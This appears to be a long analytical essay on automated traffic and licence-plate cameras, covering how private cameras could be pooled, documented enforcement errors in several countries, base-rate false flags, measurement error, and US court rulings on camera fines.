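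A single camera shows when a car passed one spot. With a pool of cameras, a searcher can see where the car went next, including places the searcher had not thought to watch. Flock also sells cameras that follow people, and journalists at 404 Media found some of these open to anyone on the internet. They watched a man rollerblading along a path in Georgia, then saw him minutes later on another camera further down. Schneier (2026) quotes their account in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*.

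A Texas sheriff's office searched the whole country for a woman who had had an abortion, and gave the abortion as its reason. Langley says the deputies were looking for a missing person whose family feared she was hurt. But according to Stanley, records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that the office had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors about charging her. She was not charged. Under either account, a homemade camera on her street would have done little to help find her, because she had gone to Dallas.

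Crawford's distinction has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. Home cameras seemed harmless to him because watching hours of video is tedious, but software now does the watching. A single camera with a searchable log can reveal a neighbour's whole routine, even if it belongs to no network. His argument is therefore less reassuring for people who live opposite a camera than for those who pass it once.

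### Joining homemade cameras together

Small systems could also be pooled, and the software would be the easy part. Because every plate is already unique, logs that list plate, time and place can be combined without any planning. At perhaps 50 bytes per entry, 1,000 cameras that each logged 5,000 cars a day would produce 250 megabytes a day, which a home computer can store and search.

Cost isn't a serious obstacle if many people share it. Matching Gwinnett County's 1,100 cameras with homemade equipment would cost $363,000, or $330 for each of 1,100 households. At Crawford's prices, 1,100 Flock cameras would cost $3.3 million a year in fees alone, although a large customer may get a discount.

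Recruiting people is harder. Three cameras are hardly more useful than one, so the first members gain little. They must also trust strangers with a log of who visits their street, and trust that other members' clocks are right and their sightings real. Flock overcame this with salespeople and contracts. As a shortcut, Brown imagined turning Teslas, Ubers and Lyfts into a moving fleet of plate readers.

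SparrowMap, the Michigan volunteer network that maps government vehicles, has already solved some of these problems. It destroys its records of private plates, but an AI agent could easily change a copy of the project to keep them, which would create a shared record of private people's movements.

Public anger can stop a company from pooling home cameras. Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, agreed with Flock in 2025 to make it easier for owners to share video with the police. The companies cancelled the partnership amid an outcry over a Super Bowl advertisement, KTNV reports. A similar outcry might not stop a volunteer network, because it has no customers to lose.

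### Evidence that would test the sceptics

If code was never the obstacle, the number of homemade cameras should barely change as agents improve. If Willison is right, it should clearly rise, with much of the increase coming from people who had never published code. Researchers could count new public projects that read plates or time cars before and after early 2025, and compare the trend with that of hobby software in general. Many builders publish nothing, so researchers could also ask police departments how often residents bring them logs from their own cameras.

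If cameras are dangerous mainly because the state can fine people, harm from private cameras should stay rare and mild as they spread. Researchers could test this by searching court records for harassment, eviction and false-report cases that involve a private log of vehicles, and compiling a list like the one the Institute for Justice keeps of cases involving police.

If sharing is the danger, misuse should fall where there is less of it, and a test of related limits is about to begin. Business Report's *Flock Safety strengthens oversight as customers push back on surveillance* lists rules that become mandatory for police customers by 1 January 2027. Officers must tie each search to a case, an audit system will flag unusual searches, and the standard storage period will fall from 30 days to seven. In September, Hall County in Georgia pledged to cut access from 124 people to 24. *Flock is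 laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that some cities have cancelled their contracts, so researchers could compare places that restricted access at different times.

The number of officers caught would be a misleading measure of misuse, because better audits catch more of them. Flock says it identified more misuse after introducing its audit tool, though the ACLU says nobody has independently evaluated the tool. Reports from victims would be a steadier measure, although publicity could increase those too. For small actors, the test of Crawford's view is whether serious harm comes mostly from people who have linked their cameras. Several dozen cases of stalking with a single homemade camera would be strong evidence against it.

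## How often the systems are wrong, and how the errors come to light

Most public knowledge about camera errors comes from faults that produced thousands of wrong tickets before somebody noticed. These cases are a poor sample of all errors, because they leave out every fault that nobody has found, and a driver who gets one puzzling $50 ticket will often just pay it. But they show where faults tend to arise and who finds them, which helps in guessing how homemade systems will go wrong.

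### The English motorway cameras

On some English motorways, the operator changes the speed limit during the day to suit the traffic and shows the current limit on electronic signs. A camera there must correctly identify both the car's speed and the limit that applied to it.

HADECS3X cameras sometimes applied the wrong speed limit. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* describes a delay of about ten seconds between the signs and the cameras. If the limit rose from 40 to 60 mph, the sign could already show 60 while the camera still enforced 40. A driver legally doing 55 would then appear to be 15 mph over the limit.

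Transport minister Lightwood said in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a statement to Parliament in December 2025, that the fault also affected drivers who had too little time to respond to a new limit. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, links the fault to a ten-second grace period that is supposed to keep cameras from activating around a change in the limit.

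National Highways, the government company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, found about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021. The affected cameras had activated about 6 million times in that period, so roughly one activation in 2,300 was wrong. Fewer drivers were wrongly accused, because police don't act on every activation. Lord Hendy, another transport minister, told the House of Lords that the number was "considerably lower" (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 21st January 2026*, 2026).

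Officials described the problem as fewer than 0.1 percent of activations, fewer than two a day, and cameras on 0.2 percent of England's roads. These figures are accurate but not very informative, because the fault could arise only around a change of limit, and most of the 6 million activations presumably happened at other times. If 1 percent of activations (60,000) came just after a change, 2,650 errors would make 4.4 percent of those wrong. A driver flagged a few seconds after the sign changed had much more reason to doubt the ticket than the official percentage suggests.

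The fault became known after a driver on the M5 challenged a speeding accusation. National Highways told the transport department about it on 10 September 2025, and ministers learned on 13 October that it was a national problem. Four days later, National Highways had its supplier stop sending variable-limit data to the police. The public heard about it in mid-December. Lightwood says the government waited to tell the public until it had an approved solution because it didn't want to undermine confidence in enforcement and change how people drove.

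National Highways had known for longer that something was wrong. The independent review commissioned by the government, known as the Westall report, dates the first warning to January 2025 (quoted in Ames, 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*). If errors continued at their average rate of about 1.5 a day, the cameras made roughly 400 more between that warning and the October shutdown.

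The review identifies ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem. It blames, among other things, "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale", poor use of data and "voices not heard". Ames, a transport journalist who has followed the case closely, is scathing about National Highways and ministers. He quotes a Daily Mail report that ministers had the review from July but didn't publish it until November.

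The errors also led police to drop many cases against drivers who had presumably been speeding. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the forces involved to cancel all prosecutions in progress, including those the fault had not affected. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and police dropped thousands of older penalties and prosecutions.

The fault was harder to repair than to find. In December 2025, National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) announced a data check that would prevent further wrong prosecutions. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that ministers still could not give a date for the full repair ten months later.

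On 17 November 2026, the roads minister, Justin Madders, told Parliament that testing had found a possible second fault, which, like the first, came from an upgrade in 2019. The Home Office had therefore decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, and National Highways was ending its contract to use them for enforcement. The supplier was Verra Mobility, whose staff also sort New York City's speed camera photographs.

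The decision made all 154 cameras effectively unusable for catching speeders, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026). *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (AutoSpies, 2026), which excerpts the same coverage, also mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds, separate from the ten-second lag. That delay may have let some drivers get away with speeding just after a limit dropped.

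The cameras had type approval, and British rules require yearly calibration, but calibration mainly checks the speed reading, which wasn't the problem. Police also examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance page, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. But an officer who saw a clear photograph, a speed of 55 and a limit of 40 would have had no obvious reason to reject the case.

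The driver might at least remember what the sign had said, but proving it could be difficult. On the day of Lightwood's statement, Britain's information regulator upheld National Highways' refusal to release details of the signs and cameras on the A1 at a particular place, date and time. National Highways had refused the request on law enforcement grounds, according to ICO's *National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)* (2025). The request may have been unrelated to the faulty cameras, but a driver would need that kind of record to show that the sign and the camera did not match.

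### Baltimore's audit

In 2012, reporters at The Baltimore Sun found that the city's own pictures disproved the speeds on some of Baltimore's camera tickets. The best-known ticket was for a Mazda supposedly doing 38 mph in a 25 mph zone, although the pictures showed it stopped at a red light. The reporters also checked tickets for lorries by working out how far each had moved between two time-stamped photographs. Some had moved much too little to have been going at the speed on the ticket.

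Xerox, the vendor, then acknowledged that about 5 percent of the tickets from five of its cameras were wrong, and blamed radar effects such as reflections. The city hired an engineering firm, URS, to audit the whole system as it had run in 2012. URS found that more than 10 percent of the tickets were wrong and about another quarter were questionable. The city had been saying that the error rate was below a quarter of one percent.

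Baltimore received these findings in the spring of 2013 and kept them confidential, but The Sun published them in January 2014. The estimate of 70,000 unjustified tickets is based on the roughly 700,000 tickets the city issued in the year in question.

Each ticket contained the evidence needed to catch the mistake. The second speed check that Britain requires would have rejected the stationary Mazda's ticket, and a reviewer could have caught the error just by comparing the photographs. Vendor staff and a police officer still let the ticket through.

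### Faults in equipment, rules and paperwork

In Ireland, faults in two fixed cameras led the authorities to invalidate more than 2,700 speeding offences, refund fines and remove penalty points, according to Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*. A report by the Comptroller and Auditor General, the state auditor, made the problem widely known in September 2026, though the police may well have found it first. At Ireland's standard speeding fine of €160, 2,700 tickets come to €432,000.

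Colorado Springs police incorrectly issued more than 2,000 citations after a software update, and drivers paid twice for one offence (Blyn, 2026, *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update*). The police say they found the mistake themselves. The fault had nothing to do with measuring speed, so even a driver who really was speeding can get a wrong second bill.

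In late 2024, New York City's transit authority admitted that its bus cameras had led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets, some 870 of them for cars that were parked legally. The software recognised parked cars well enough but applied the wrong parking rules to some streets. The mistake became public after drivers complained about tickets for parking where the street signs allowed it.

A bus camera can make this mistake in more ways than a speed camera, because whether parking is legal depends on the street, the side of the street, the hour and sometimes the day, and somebody has to enter all of that correctly. A neighbourhood group that builds a parking detector would have to enter the same information, and would probably do it less carefully, since nobody pays its members to check every sign.

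In May 2026, The Conversation discussed various disputes over Australia's phone and seat-belt cameras. Australian states can hold drivers responsible for a passenger's belt, and drivers have objected to being fined when a sleeping passenger slipped out of the shoulder strap. In such cases the software may have classified the picture correctly, and the dispute is about whether the driver could have done anything.

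In 2023 Queensland acknowledged that it had wrongly doubled the demerit points of nearly 2,000 drivers after seat-belt offences. Its transport department found the error, which was in how the state applied the penalty.

South Australia's police withdrew about 8,000 speeding fines worth A$4.7 million in November 2026 because mobile cameras had not complied with the rules, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026). The error was in the procedures for testing the cameras, according to Cedar News' *SA Police forced to tear-up more than 8000 Speeding Fines* (2026). The speed readings may have been right, but the police couldn't rely on them without a proper test.

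Greece had a similar problem the same month. Focus FM's *Φιάσκο με τις κάμερες* (2026) reports that the authorities cancelled thousands of camera fines because they had not completed an essential administrative step. Some drivers had already paid.

Baltimore is the only one of these places where the equipment has been clearly shown to misread speeds, though Ireland may be another. Elsewhere the systems mostly detected the car correctly but applied the wrong speed limit, parking rule or number of penalties, or the paperwork behind them was defective. Better vision software alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Current AI models recognise cars, phones and plates far better than older software did, but that would not have stopped the English cameras from applying a different limit from the one on the sign.

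The South Australian and Greek cases also make a simple count of "errors" misleading. Public programmes cancel tickets for reasons that don't apply to private builders. For example, a homeowner who never tests a camera won't have to withdraw anything because of improper testing. Comparing the number of cancelled public tickets with the number of mistakes hobbyists admit would therefore make hobbyists look far more accurate than they are.

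Outsiders were able to find several of the largest faults because they had something to examine. The M5 driver had an accusation to challenge, Baltimore's reporters had timestamped photographs, and New York's drivers had tickets that named a street. Drivers on a neighbour's private list would have no accusation, photograph or ticket to examine.

### What a reviewer can see

Human reviewers can catch only errors that the evidence shows. Supporters of automated enforcement often cite human review as a safeguard against error, and reviewers in Modesto and New York City do reject many cases. Careful review should have stopped the ticket for the stationary Mazda. It was unlikely to catch the English fault, because the officer would have needed a separate record of the signs. It would not have helped in South Australia, because a photograph doesn't show whether somebody tested the camera correctly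 that morning.

A reviewer who expects the software to be right can miss even a visible error. In 2023 the Dutch police fined Tim Hansen, an IT specialist, €380 for holding a phone while driving, although he had been scratching his head. The software mistook his raised hand for one holding a phone, and the person who checked the photograph agreed.

Research on visual search suggests that people are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport baggage scans. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30 percent, because people who rarely find anything start to answer "no" too quickly.

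A ticket reviewer's job is a bit different, because the rare item is a mistaken flag, but the same thing could easily happen. Someone who has approved 200 correct tickets in a row has little reason to expect that the next one is wrong. Reviewers might therefore be worst at catching errors in the most accurate systems. Those systems make fewer errors, but each one matters just as much to the driver.

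A small actor has the opposite problem, at least at first. Many of the flags may be wrong, which keeps the reviewer alert but creates a lot of work. The reviewer is also usually the person who built the system, and often the person annoyed about the speeding or parking. A shop owner who already suspects a customer will probably look at a blurred picture less sceptically than a stranger would.

A builder can help the reviewer most by providing independent evidence. A parking detector could save a picture of the street sign along with the car. A speed detector could save two precisely timed photographs that show marks on the road, so that anyone could recalculate the speed. An agent can add either feature quickly, but the builder has to know to ask for it.

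### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Rules cause errors even when everyone agrees on the facts. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They used a sensor to record a car's speed during a commute of about an hour. They then gave the speeds and the speed limits to 52 programmers, who each independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

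All the programmers worked from the same data, and a speed limit is about as clear as a law can be. Yet their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The researchers divided the programmers into groups, telling one to follow the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a detailed specification that someone with legal knowledge had reviewed. The specification reduced the differences but did not remove them.

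Programmers can make defensible choices and no arithmetical mistakes, yet issue very different numbers of tickets from the same speed readings. If a car does 66 mph in a 65 mph zone for one minute and a sensor takes a reading every second, a program that counts each reading as an offence issues 60 tickets. A program that counts the whole minute as one offence issues one ticket, and a program with a 5 mph tolerance issues none.

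The programmers also had to decide matters that the law leaves to a police officer's judgment, such as whether a driver who slows to the limit for two seconds and then speeds up again has committed a second offence, and how soon a driver must comply when the limit drops. The second question arose in practice with cameras on England's motorways.

Each builder's coding agent would answer such questions, usually without the builder noticing. A landlord might ask for a list of cars that stay overnight more than three times a week. Suppose a visitor's car stays every night from Friday through Monday. If the program counts any seven-day period, the car has stayed four times and goes on the list. If it counts calendar weeks starting on Monday, the car has stayed three times in one week and once in the next, so it is left off.

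There is reason to think agents would do better than the 52 programmers. A builder can ask an agent to list its assumptions, write a test for each one and explain what happens in unusual cases, all in a few minutes. Few people working alone on an assigned program would do that unprompted. The results from the experiment's third group also suggest that clearer instructions make programs more alike, and an agent could help a builder write them.

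The agents' answers may also vary less, because many builders would use the same few models. That would make systems more consistent, but it could spread one bad assumption to thousands of them. If a popular model tends to count every sensor reading as an offence, all its users will get absurdly long lists of offenders. That mistake would be obvious, but a tendency to ignore school holidays, or to treat a disabled-parking permit as no permit, would be much harder to notice.

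Researchers could cheaply repeat the experiment with agents by giving several of them the same commute data and one-sentence request, running each one 50 times, and comparing the numbers of tickets. They should write some of the requests the way an angry resident would, because such systems will often get instructions like that.

### The effect of one video frame on a speed reading

A homemade speed camera can be wrong even if its rule is perfect. A car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, crosses a marked 10-metre stretch in 0.746 seconds. A camera that films 30 frames a second records about 22.4 frames in that time.

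If the software detects the car one frame late at the first line, it counts 21.4 frames and calculates about 31.4 mph. If the delay is at the second line instead, it calculates about 28.7 mph. Either error moves the reading about 4.5 percent, or 1.3 to 1.4 mph, from the true speed of 30 mph.

For small errors, the general formula is

relative error ≈ v / (d × r)

where v is the car's speed in metres a second, d the length of the marked stretch in metres and r the number of frames a second. Here that is 13.4 / (10 × 30), or 4.5 percent. The error grows with speed, because a faster car spends fewer frames between the lines. At 60 mph it is already about 9 percent.

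Police equipment is much more accurate than this. A British force's radar camera passed its yearly check in May 2026 with a tolerance of 1 mph at every test speed from 18 to 149 mph, according to Sensys Gatso's *Gatso camera calibration certificate* (2026). The tolerance for the half-second gap between its photographs is 5 milliseconds, while one frame of ordinary video lasts 33 milliseconds.

The builder can cut the error in the homemade figure to 1.5 percent by tripling the marked stretch to 30 metres, if the camera can see that far clearly. Filming at 60 frames a second, which many cheap cameras can do, also reduces the error.

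The simplest protection is to leave a margin above the speed limit. If the program flags every car above 30 mph, one late frame is enough to record a driver doing a legal 29 at 30.3 and flag the car. If it flags only cars above 40, it would take an error of more than five frames to flag a driver doing 30. New York City's cameras leave a margin of about this size. A builder who doesn't know about frame errors may set the program to flag anything over the posted limit of 30.

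### Why most flags can be wrong

Small measurement errors matter a great deal when most drivers obey the rule. In an invented example, 2,000 cars a day use a street and 1 percent of them speed. The software catches 95 percent of the speeders and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other cars. The figures for a real street could differ considerably.

Of the 20 speeders, the software flags 19. Of the 1,980 other cars, it wrongly flags 2 percent, or about 40. That makes about 59 flags a day, of which about 40, or 68 percent, are wrong.

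The formula for the false flag share, the fraction of all flags that are wrong, is

false flag share = (1 − p) × e / [(1 − p) × e + p × s]

where p is the share of cars that break the rule, s the share of rule-breakers that the software catches, and e the share of other cars that it wrongly flags.

Most of this software's flags are wrong, even though it is right about 98 percent of the cars that pass. That accuracy would be a good reason to trust the software about a car picked at random, but the builder acts only on the flagged cars.

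The result depends heavily on how common the offence is:

| Share of cars speeding | True flags a day | False flags a day | False flag share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 36 | 16% |
| 1% | 19 | about 40 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1.9 | about 40 | 95% |

The same software therefore performs quite well on a street with many speeders and very badly on a street with few. If the camera succeeds in slowing drivers down, there are fewer true flags but about as many false ones, so a larger share of the accused are innocent.

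Real offences can be very rare. The Queensland Audit Office reported in 2025 that the state's phone and seat-belt cameras had assessed about 208 million vehicles in 2024, from which the state issued about 114,000 fines, or roughly one for every 1,800 vehicles. If offences were that rare, software with the invented error rates above would be wrong in more than 97 percent of its flags. Queensland's programme can work only because its software is much more selective than that, and because people check the pictures it flags before anyone is fined.

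Review also helps in the invented example. If a reviewer checks every flag, rejecting 90 percent of the false ones and accepting 95 percent of the true ones, about 4 false and 18 true flags remain each day, so 18 percent of the accusations are still wrong. For only 5 percent of flags to be false without review, the software would have to wrongly flag just one law-abiding car a day, or about one in 2,000.

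The errors affect people who pass every day the most. A careful driver who uses the street 250 days a year can expect about five false flags a year. If the errors are random and the builder treats three flags as proof of habitual speeding, that driver has an 88 percent chance of being listed. Someone who drives through once is unlikely to be flagged at all. The builder may take repeated flags as confirmation, although each pass gives the software another chance to be wrong.

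The errors probably wouldn't be random, and that could make things worse for a few drivers. The software may misread a dark car every time because it detects the car late at the first line, while a regular driver with a pale car might never have a problem.

The same arithmetic applies to public cameras, but they do better because a radar reading with a second check and a margin of about 10 mph rarely flags a law-abiding driver. The known fault in England's cameras made only about 0.04 percent of their flags false, while URS's audit of Baltimore's cameras found that more than 10 percent were false. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the English one covers a single fault and the Baltimore one covers every kind of error URS could find. But they suggest that error rates can differ by a very large factor between official programmes, so a comparison with "traffic cameras" in general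 means little unless it specifies which ones.

### What would settle how homemade systems compare

The best evidence would come from testing homemade and official systems on the same cars. Researchers could film a street for a week while a calibrated police-grade instrument records every car's true speed. They could then give 50 people who can't program the footage and the length of a marked stretch, and ask each of them to have an AI agent build a program that lists speeding cars. Comparing the lists with the true speeds would show what share of the cars each program flagged were not speeding, and comparing the lists with one another would show how much the programs' rules differ.

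The test needs a large but practical number of law-abiding cars. If a program wrongly flags none of 6,000 such cars, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of false flags is below about one in 2,000. On the invented street, that many law-abiding cars pass in just over three days. Measuring how well the program catches speeders takes longer, because only about 20 speeders pass each day, or 140 a week.

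Recorded footage would make the homemade systems look more accurate than they are, though, because a real camera gets knocked out of position, faces low sun and works at night. So the researchers should also put some of the devices on real houses and return unannounced after six months to check whether each program still follows the rule its owner thinks it follows. The English fault began with an upgrade, and an owner with an AI agent can upgrade a program every evening.

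An approved camera should go through the same test, including the human review, because approval by itself doesn't show how often the camera is wrong on an ordinary street. Official procedures would be a useful model for the measurements, but they omit some devices, such as bus-lane cameras in the Home Office handbook. For many small actors, the most relevant test would cover parking or time spent in a place.

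Full type approval is not realistic for every homemade device. Manufacturers told a trade body that the British process had delayed products by three to five years, according to Highways Magazine, while a hobbyist's program may change several times in a week. A cheaper approach would be a standard set of test videos with known answers, which an owner's agent could run automatically after every change. The main cost would be making good videos. The publisher would also have to replace some of them regularly, because agents might otherwise write programs that pass the test but fail on the street.

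The results could change people's minds either way. If ordinary users' programs were set with a sensible margin and fewer than one in 20 of their flags were wrong, error would be a weak reason to object to them. If most of the flags were wrong, as in the invented example, a list of cars from a neighbour's garage would not justify even knocking on someone's door.

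## What courts have required before a camera can punish

In 2009 a federal appeals court let Chicago fine car owners for red-light violations even when somebody else was driving. Six years later, Missouri's Supreme Court struck down a more lenient St. Louis ordinance, which excused owners who could show that somebody else was driving, because of how it defined the offence. American courts have rarely objected to the use of cameras to accuse people, and have focused more on what a city must do before it collects a fine.

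### Fining an owner who was not driving

Chicago began installing its cameras in 2003. The fine was $90, and the car's owner owed it no matter who had driven. An owner could avoid it by showing that the car or its plates had been stolen, or that the car had been sold, but not by naming another driver. Several owners who said they had not been driving sued the city under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking property without due process of law.

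In *Idris v. City of Chicago*, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2009) rejected all their arguments. The strictest constitutional review applies only to fundamental rights, and he wrote that nobody has a fundamental right to run a red light or avoid a camera on a public street. Chicago therefore needed only a rational reason for its rule. A camera reliably shows which car ran the light but is less likely to show who was driving. If owners could blame someone else, they would name friends or children, and the city could hardly ever prove them wrong. An owner who paid could still ask the driver for the money.

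In St. Louis the cameras photographed only the back of the car. Once the city proved that a car had run a red light and that the defendant owned it, the court had to presume that the defendant was driving. The fine was $100. Sarah Tupper and Sandra Thurmond admitted that their cars had run red lights, but objected that the ordinance made them prove they were not driving.

Chief Justice Breckenridge (2015), in *Sarah Tupper v. City of St. Louis*, agreed with them. Her opinion distinguishes several kinds of presumption. A permissive inference lets a court conclude that the owner was driving but doesn't require it to. A stronger presumption requires the owner to produce some evidence, after which the city must still prove its case. The strongest rebuttable presumption requires the owner to convince the court, so an owner whose evidence leaves the court undecided loses. The US Supreme Court banned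 this last kind from criminal trials in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) because the prosecution has to prove every element of a crime. St. Louis would drop a case only if the owner supplied "satisfactory evidence", and the Missouri court took this to mean that the owner had to convince the court.

Chicago made it an offence to own a car that ran a red light, so the city never had to prove who drove. In St. Louis, the offence was running the light, which only a driver can do. Chicago's rule was harsher, but it didn't presume anything about the owner's conduct.

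St. Louis also tried to end the lawsuit by dropping the pending tickets against both women on the day of their first court hearing, then arguing that they had nothing left to sue about. One judge dissented on that ground. The majority let the case continue because the city was still enforcing the ordinance. If dropping tickets ended such a lawsuit, a city could keep a doubtful programme going by cancelling the tickets of the few people who hire lawyers.

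Missouri's Supreme Court did not ban cameras, and it noted that a city could photograph the driver and use the picture as proof. The City of St. Louis' *Missouri Supreme Court Deems St. Louis Red Light Safety Camera Ordinance Invalid* (2015) therefore presented the decision as guidance on how to run a programme. But of the 258 agencies that replied to the Missouri Department of Transportation's *Automated Enforcement Survey* (2018), only one city, Hannibal, reported having cameras.

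### Why a civil fine gets less protection

Missouri's court applied criminal rules to a $100 ticket, whereas Chicago could treat its $90 fine as an ordinary civil penalty. Prosecutors must prove a criminal charge beyond a reasonable doubt, but in most civil cases the government has to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

Comparing the harm of the two possible mistakes helps to explain the difference. Let W be the harm of punishing an innocent person, L the harm of letting a guilty one go, and p the probability of guilt. Punishing does less harm on average than not punishing when

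p × L > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + L)

If punishing an innocent person is as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold for punishment is a 50 percent probability of guilt. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. Courts don't set numbers like these, but prison and a criminal record do much more damage than a small fine, so the law requires more certainty before imposing them.

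The same arithmetic shows why courts disagree over presuming that a car's owner was driving. Suppose owners are driving in 75 percent of the violations involving their cars. Proof of ownership alone would then meet the civil standard but leave far too much doubt for a criminal conviction.

Civil cases also need less procedure. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts have weighed what a person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the safeguard would cost the government. If bringing an officer to a hearing costs a city $100 and lowers the chance of a wrong $90 fine by five percentage points, the officer's presence prevents an average of $4.50 in wrongful fines per hearing. Chicago's camera hearings worked like its parking hearings, which the same federal court had approved in 1997.

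Calling a penalty civil doesn't always settle how courts treat it. Missouri classed prosecutions under city ordinances as civil cases with "quasi-criminal aspects", because they involved prosecutors, pleas and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Judge Breckenridge compared the $100 camera fine with a parking rule that her court had upheld in 1973, relying on a case about a $20 fine. Parking tickets carried no jail time and did not affect the owner's licence, whereas a red-light conviction added two points to it. She also observed that many people would not consider $100 a small fine.

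### Programmes that broke state law

On the day it decided *Tupper*, the same court ruled on a case with much better evidence. A camera in St. Peters had photographed Bonnie Roeder's face as well as her plate, and a jury found her guilty, but the city still lost. Under its ordinance, camera tickets added no points to a licence, while state law required two points for any moving violation. The court struck out that rule for future cases, but it would not give Roeder points after the city had told her in writing that there would be none.

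The state transport department's survey describes both Missouri ordinances as unconstitutional, although the St. Peters ordinance failed because it conflicted with a statute. Judges have also given different accounts of why Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down Minneapolis's camera ordinance in 2007. Breckenridge cites the ruling as finding a presumption about owners unconstitutional, while Easterbrook says the ordinance failed under Minnesota law because the city's approach differed from the state's. Easterbrook's description is more accurate, since the main problem was a conflict with a state act that required uniform traffic rules.

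The Florida cities of Orlando and Aventura lost in 2014 for a similar reason. They had fined drivers under their own ordinances before the state authorised red-light cameras in July 2010. The Daily Signal's *Florida Supreme Court Rules Against Red-Light Cameras* (2014) reports that the court found these ordinances "expressly preempted by state law" and declined to discuss whether cameras were a good idea.

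Cities are vulnerable to challenges based on state law because they have only the powers their state gives them, and states usually want drivers to face the same rules everywhere. Judges also prefer to avoid a constitutional question if a statute can decide the case. Drivers' lawyers have another reason to rely on state law, since the Constitution offers little help against a fine of about $100. *Lights, Camera . . . Ticket*, a law journal comment on the Chicago case, predicted that the decision would weaken challenges under the Fourteenth Amendment.

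A city that loses in court because its cameras conflict with a state statute can often keep or restore them, since legislators can change the statute. Florida's legislators had already changed the law by the time Orlando and Aventura lost. A driver who wins on these grounds may therefore get a refund without stopping the cameras for long.

### Notice and a chance to see the pictures

A notice can be defective even if nothing is wrong with the photograph. An earlier St. Louis notice didn't tell owners that they could plead not guilty and go to trial, and a Missouri appeals court invalidated the ordinance as the city had applied it. The city then rewrote the form.

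Chicago's code required the city to send a second notice before finding an owner liable, but the city didn't send one. In a lawsuit over tickets going back to 2003, Judge Kathleen Kennedy held that skipping the notice violated drivers' due process rights. Techdirt's *Judge Voids Tons Of Chicago Traffic Camera Tickets Over Due Process Concerns* describes the tickets as void, though the immediate effect of her ruling was to let the lawsuit continue.

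A proposed class action in Colorado accuses a city near Denver of giving people 30 days to answer a speed camera ticket when state law requires at least 45, according to Law360's *Colo. City Cut Speed Camera Response Deadline, Driver Says*.

A notice is useful only if the owner can check the accusation. The City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Enforcement* rules let ticketed motorists see both the photographs and the video. A picture helped one Florida man who, according to Nott, was cited for riding a scooter past a stopped school bus. He didn't own the scooter, had not been in the area, and could point out that the tag in the picture was unclear. The authorities cancelled the citation only after news coverage.

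### Who may hear the case

Cities often send camera disputes to their own hearing officers instead of the courts. State supreme courts have disagreed about whether cities may do this, mostly because state laws differ.

Bradley Walker paid a $120 camera ticket in Toledo, Ohio, then sued for a refund on behalf of other drivers. He argued that the city could not set up its own hearings because only a municipal court could decide traffic cases. In *Walker v. Toledo* (2014), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the city. Ohio's constitution gives cities broad powers of self-government, and the statute on municipal courts did not give those courts exclusive control over civil penalties that a city imposes through an administrative process. Drivers had to use that process before they could go to court. In 2019, however, Ohio's legislature required cities to file these cases in municipal court.

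Des Moines lost a similar dispute in *Weizberg v. Des Moines* (2018). The city used cameras on an interstate highway and sent contested tickets to an administrative hearing. The Iowa Supreme Court held that state law gave such cases to the district court, so the city could not create its own tribunal.

The federal Constitution does not require a judge to decide whether someone owes a small fine. In the Chicago case, Judge Easterbrook allowed hearing officers to decide from photographs and documents, without the usual ban on hearsay, partly because a state court could correct their mistakes. Owners could raise defences such as an obscured signal or the need to make way for an ambulance. Easterbrook refused to review all the hearing rules at once and told the owners to object at their own hearings.

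The person who decides must be neutral, though. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), another Ohio case, a village mayor had convicted a driver of two traffic offences. The mayor was also responsible for the village's finances, and fines from his court supplied a large part of its income. The US Supreme Court held that the driver was entitled to a judge without that financial interest. A city whose budget depends on camera fines should therefore keep its hearing officers independent of the officials who manage its finances.

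Florida offers owners a local hearing and then an appeal to a court. According to a decision of Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit Court, the court reviews only the existing record, checking whether the hearing was fair, whether the hearing officer followed the law and whether the evidence supports the findings. An owner who forgets to bring a document to the local hearing may therefore have no later chance to use it.

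In November 2026 a Florida judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit over how Hillsborough County handles appeals against school-bus camera tickets (LaGrone, 2026, *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed*). The driver who sued wants to represent other ticketed drivers too. LaGrone had reported in August that similar Florida lawsuits were facing dismissals and delays (2026, *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks*).

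### How much the vendor may decide

Luis Torres Jimenez got a ticket in Aventura, Florida, for turning right at a red light where a sign forbade it. He did not deny making the turn but objected that the vendor, American Traffic Solutions, had examined the pictures before any police officer did. Midpage's *Luis Torres Jimenez v. State* (2018) describes how the vendor checked whether the pictures were usable and the plate legible, watched a 12-second video, and applied the city's written rules, such as where the stop line was. It put some cases into a "working" database for the police and the rest into a "non-working" one that the police never received.

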